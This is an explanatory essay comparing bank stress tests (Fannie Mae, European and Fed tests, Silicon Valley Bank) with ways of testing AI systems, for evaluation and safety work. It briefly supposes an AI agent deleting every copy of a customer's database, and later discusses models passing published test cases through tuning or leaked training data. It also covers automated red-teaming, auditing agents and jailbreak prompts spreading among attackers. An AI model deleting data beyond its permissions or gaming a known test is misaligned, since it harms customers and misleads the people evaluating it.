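A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to its causes. Quartz reports that in 2023 Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, proposed one in which regulators would try to identify what it would take to make a bank fail.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and holds $100 billion of long-term bonds, which lose about 6% of their value for each percentage-point rise in interest rates. A rise of about 1.7 points would wipe out the capital. The analysts then consider whether such a rise is plausible. Ten-year US government bond yields rose by more than two points in 2022, so at the end of 2021 this calculation would have been more useful to the bank than another recession scenario.

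The same reasoning works for an AI agent. Suppose an agent deletes every copy of a customer's database. This can happen only if the agent has permission to delete the data, can reach the backups, can act without a person's approval, and attempts the deletion. The developer can remove any of the first three conditions, even if it has no idea how likely the attempt is. Reverse tests are therefore especially useful for irreversible failures. They can also cover crowding if the chosen failure hits many companies at once. Their main weakness is that somebody has to think of the failure first.

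### Automated search for failures

People tend to test the situations they can imagine, so engineers also use programs to search for failures. They developed one such method, *adaptive stress testing*, for aircraft collision-avoidance software and later applied it to cars. The program controls the surroundings in a simulator. For a car approaching a crossing, it might control how a pedestrian moves and how noisy the car's sensors are. The program gets a reward for bringing the car closer to a collision and a penalty for each improbable move. Over many attempts, it learns to find collisions that need as few strange events as possible.

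In a simplified case with ten steps, the pedestrian keeps walking at each step with probability 0.9, stops with probability 0.09 or breaks into a run with probability 0.01. One route to a collision needs two runs at particular moments and eight steps of walking, and has a probability of 0.01² × 0.9⁸, or about one in 23,000. Another needs five stops at particular moments and five steps of walking, and has a probability of about one in 290,000. The search should rank the first route above the second, and engineers would fix it first.

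The chance of a collision in the simulator is at least the sum of the probabilities of these two routes, but it could be far higher, because the search may have missed other routes. It also depends on the assumed behaviour of pedestrians.

For language models, the searcher is often another language model, called an *auditing agent*. It plays the user, makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A grading model then scores the transcripts. Eshra and colleagues describe one such tool, Bloom, which generates scenarios and measures how often a specified behaviour appears in them and how severe it is. If the behaviour appears in 30 of 100 scenarios, 30% is its rate in the generated scenarios, not in real use.

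Eshra and colleagues make the same point about automated red-teaming, in which programs search for prompts that cause failures. The search shows where and how a model fails, but because it concentrates on those prompts, it doesn't show how common they are. Importance sampling and subset simulation keep track of this, so they can estimate the probability of failure under a stated mix of prompts.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret because the attempts aren't a random sample, so the rule of three doesn't apply. Testers can calibrate the search by planting known flaws in copies of the model and counting how many it finds. If it finds 80% of them, and the testers thought beforehand that a real flaw had a 10% chance of existing, a clean search lowers that chance to about 2.2%. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the true reduction could be smaller. Search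 tools can also cause crowding if every developer uses the same one.

### Tests over many rounds

A single-round test can't show feedback, because nobody has had time to react. To measure it, testers need real or simulated users, a rule or opportunity for those users to change their behaviour, and repeated measurements. After each round, the users see what worked, and the developer retrains or adjusts the model as it would after release. The testers record failures separately for different kinds of user, because a model can treat a small group badly and still have a low average failure rate.

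Consider a safety filter that stops 99% of attackers in the first round. Before each new round, every attacker with a working prompt passes it to two others. Ignoring new discoveries, the share of attackers who succeed triples each time:

| Round | No repairs | Developer blocks half of the working prompts each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 27% | 3.4% |
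| 5 | 81% | 5.1% |

A one-round test would give 1% in both cases. Testing over several rounds would show that the developer has to block more than two thirds of the working prompts each round to stop the problem from growing. Knowing this is probably more useful than having a precise estimate of the 1% figure.

The result depends on how the users behave, and testers have to choose that behavior if the users are simulated. Volunteers are more realistic, but they are expensive, and testers can't ethically expose them to serious harm.

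### When a shared model fails for everyone

A test of crowding has to make the same component fail in many organisations at once. Testers first list everyone who depends on the component and what each would use instead, then switch it off for all of them together, usually in a simulation.

Suppose 20 insurers each use the same AI model to check 1,000 claims a day. If the model fails, each plans to send its claims to the same agency, whose staff can handle 3,000 a day. All 20 insurers pass if testers switch off the model for one insurer at a time. But if testers switch it off for all of them at once, the agency receives 20,000 claims on the first day and 17,000 have to wait.

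A model that keeps running but makes the same mistake everywhere is more dangerous than one that stops, because nobody switches to the backup. Testers can insert a known wrong answer into every system that relies on the model and count how many catch it. If those systems mostly use similar models to check answers, few may catch it. This test does not measure the probability that the shared model will fail, and it is hard for outsiders to run because usually only the model's provider knows who all its customers are.

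### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small random group of users and expands the group only if nothing goes wrong. Before starting, it writes down what it will measure, how long each stage will last and which results will make it restore the old version.

The small stages reveal common failures well but rare ones poorly. For a service with a million conversations a day, the table shows how long it takes to reach a 95% chance of at least one failure.

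| Failure rate | 1% of users | 10% of users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 hours | 43 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 8 years | 300 days | 30 days |

Releasing a model to a small share of users first limits the damage done before people notice a problem and respond. It doesn't change the average number of conversations before the first failure. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 conversations, users have a million conversations a day, and the company takes four days to notice the problem and restore the old version. A full release would cause about 4,000 failures in that time, and a release to 1% of users would cause about 40.

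In a staged release, the choice of measure matters more than the size of each stage. A rollback threshold based on users' approval would not have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the small group who tried it seemed to like it. A threshold based on the expert testers' doubts might have stopped it, if OpenAI had set the threshold in advance. After seeing the results, a team that wants to release can find reasons to give more weight to the good ones.

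Thresholds also cause false alarms. If a harmless version has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold on any day, it has a 26% chance of crossing it at least once in 30 days. Developers could adopt the Basel zones, pausing the expansion after a yellow result and restoring the old version only after a red one.

A staged release measures the failure rate among real users and captures some feedback, but it misses feedback that depends on scale. For example, a navigation app that recommends a quiet street to only 1% of drivers won't cause the traffic jam that a full release would.

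### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, calls the first American attempt to base capital requirements on a stress test "a spectacular failure". The test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which by mid-2008 held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. In 2002, three prominent economists concluded that companies that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Starting that year, the two companies' supervisor tested every quarter whether they could survive ten years of trouble in the housing market, combined with a large rise or fall in interest rates. Both companies passed for 24 quarters in a row. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

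One cause was an outdated model. The supervisor had fitted it to mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it, although lending had changed. In the old data, borrowers who had financed more than 90% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as those who had financed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. The model predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years, but the actual figure reached 2.5%.

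Frame and colleagues gave the model the house prices that actually followed, so this error didn't come from a bad forecast of prices. Refitting the model every quarter with the data available at the time would have halved the errors during the housing crash. Adding information such as borrowers' credit scores would have revealed the shortage of capital a year before the companies failed.

The scenario was also too mild. House prices in it rose for the first ten quarters and later fell 11% from their peak, while the real fall was 18%. The improved model, run with the real path of house prices, would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. But this calculation relies on hindsight, and Frame and colleagues don't treat the mild scenario as a fault in itself. A regulator could always choose a scenario severe enough that no company could fail afterwards, but the capital might cost more than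 the added safety is worth.

Finally, the test covered only the mortgages that the companies already had, but mortgages made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. Testing a new AI model by replaying its predecessor's conversations similarly leaves out the conversations that people will have with the new model.

### European banks that passed

In July 2010 European regulators tested 91 banks. Only seven failed, and none was Irish, according to DW's *Stress tests* (2010). The Irish Times reported that Allied Irish Banks passed with €352 million to spare and Bank of Ireland with €933 million. Within months, Irish banks needed bailouts. Euromoney's *Europe's latest bank stress test fails to impress* contrasts the total shortfall of €3.5 billion that the regulators found with the $75 billion that ten large banks had to raise after the American test of 2009.

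The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011) reports that the next year's test found only eight banks short of capital, all relatively small. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the test but came close to collapse less than 12 weeks later. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* explains that the scenario had not included a government default, which investors feared most. The head of the European Banking Authority admitted that the test had failed to reassure markets.

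A pass means only that a bank should survive the chosen scenario, so Dexia's trouble doesn't prove that the calculations were wrong. The Irish results are harder to excuse, because the 2010 scenario included a second recession and a shock to government debt. The European organisers had little power to challenge the banks' data or make weak banks raise capital. Testers are more likely to report bad results when someone has a plan for dealing with them. In the American test, regulators could announce a large shortfall because banks that couldn't raise the money privately could get it from the Treasury.

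### Rising interest rates in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. It had never taken the Fed's stress test. The bank reached the size threshold only at the end of 2021, and newly eligible banks got two to three years to prepare (Fortune, 2023).

Taking the stress test might not have helped the bank. CU Times (2023) found that, except in 2013 and 2015, the scenarios had almost always combined a recession with falling short-term rates. According to Mises Wire, the severe scenario for 2022 had ten-year yields of 0.7% and inflation of 1.3%. Low rates would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

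The Fed chose such scenarios because its policy was to begin with a sharp rise in unemployment and make the other figures fit a typical recession, in which interest rates usually fall (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025). This made each scenario realistic as a recession but left out a danger that came from a growing economy with high inflation. The Fannie Mae test, by contrast, included a large rise in interest rates, as the law required, but its fall in house prices was too small.

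Scenarios were only part of the problem in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review also blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision. That summer the Fed tried an additional scenario on the eight largest banks, with rising rates and high inflation expectations. Most regional banks, the kind investors were worried about, took no test that year, according to Axios' *Fed says nation's largest banks can withstand severe economic shock* (2023).

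Despite these failures, stress tests may have made banks safer. The Fed reports that the capital ratios of the banks it tests have more than doubled since 2009, and credits both the tests and stricter capital rules. Extra capital protects a bank even if the next crisis is nothing like the test scenario. Similarly, if an AI developer responds to a bad test result by restricting what an agent can access, the restriction can also limit failures that nobody tested for.

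### Adapting to a known test

Institutions that know a test in advance can prepare for it without becoming safer. Suppose a bank can choose between two investments:

| Loss in each scenario | Recession | Rising rates |
|---|---|---|
| Investment A | 30% | 10% |
| Investment B | 5% | 40% |

If the bank knows that the test will be a recession, switching from A to B cuts its measured loss from 30% to 5% but raises its worst possible loss from 30% to 40%. If the regulator runs both scenarios and counts the worse result, the switch raises the bank's measured loss from 30% to 40%. If the regulator instead picks one of the two at random after the bank has invested, the switch raises the average measured loss from 20% to 22.5%.

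The Fed has nevertheless moved towards more disclosure. On September 30, 2026, its board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks had sued in 2024, complaining that secret models produced volatile and sometimes unjustified requirements, according to Hintze (2026). The Fed argues that disclosure will help banks plan and let outsiders improve the models.

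Barr, who cast the vote against, had already warned in February that public comment on the models would make the tests "stagnate" (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). He also objected to model changes that made the 2026 test less severe. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that in June the banks' total capital fell by less under the scenario than in any test since the 2020 reforms. Either stronger banks or an easier test would produce that result.

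Fannie Mae's test supports Barr's fear of stagnation. The law required the supervisor to publish the whole model, and Frame and colleagues suggest that this made the model cumbersome to change. They offer this as one possible reason it wasn't updated, however, and the outdated model would have failed even if neither company had tried to exploit it.

The new rules include one protection against tuning. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, says that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year and that the Fed will count the one with the larger loss. It also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, who would use the test as a flexible way to find weaknesses instead of using it to set capital requirements. Banks would then have less reason to tune their portfolios to the test, but a bad result would no longer raise their capital requirements.

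AI testers can measure adaptation to a test directly by writing twice as many cases as they need and publishing a random half. If a model passes 98% of 1,000 published cases and 90% of 1,000 hidden ones, the gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 10. Because the testers chose the published cases at random, a gap this large almost certainly means that the developer tuned the model to those cases or that they leaked into its training data.

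Outsiders can't check hidden cases for mistakes, and a developer whose system fails may not learn what to fix. Testers can reduce both problems by publishing each set after using it and writing a new one for the next round, though changing the cases makes scores harder to compare over time.
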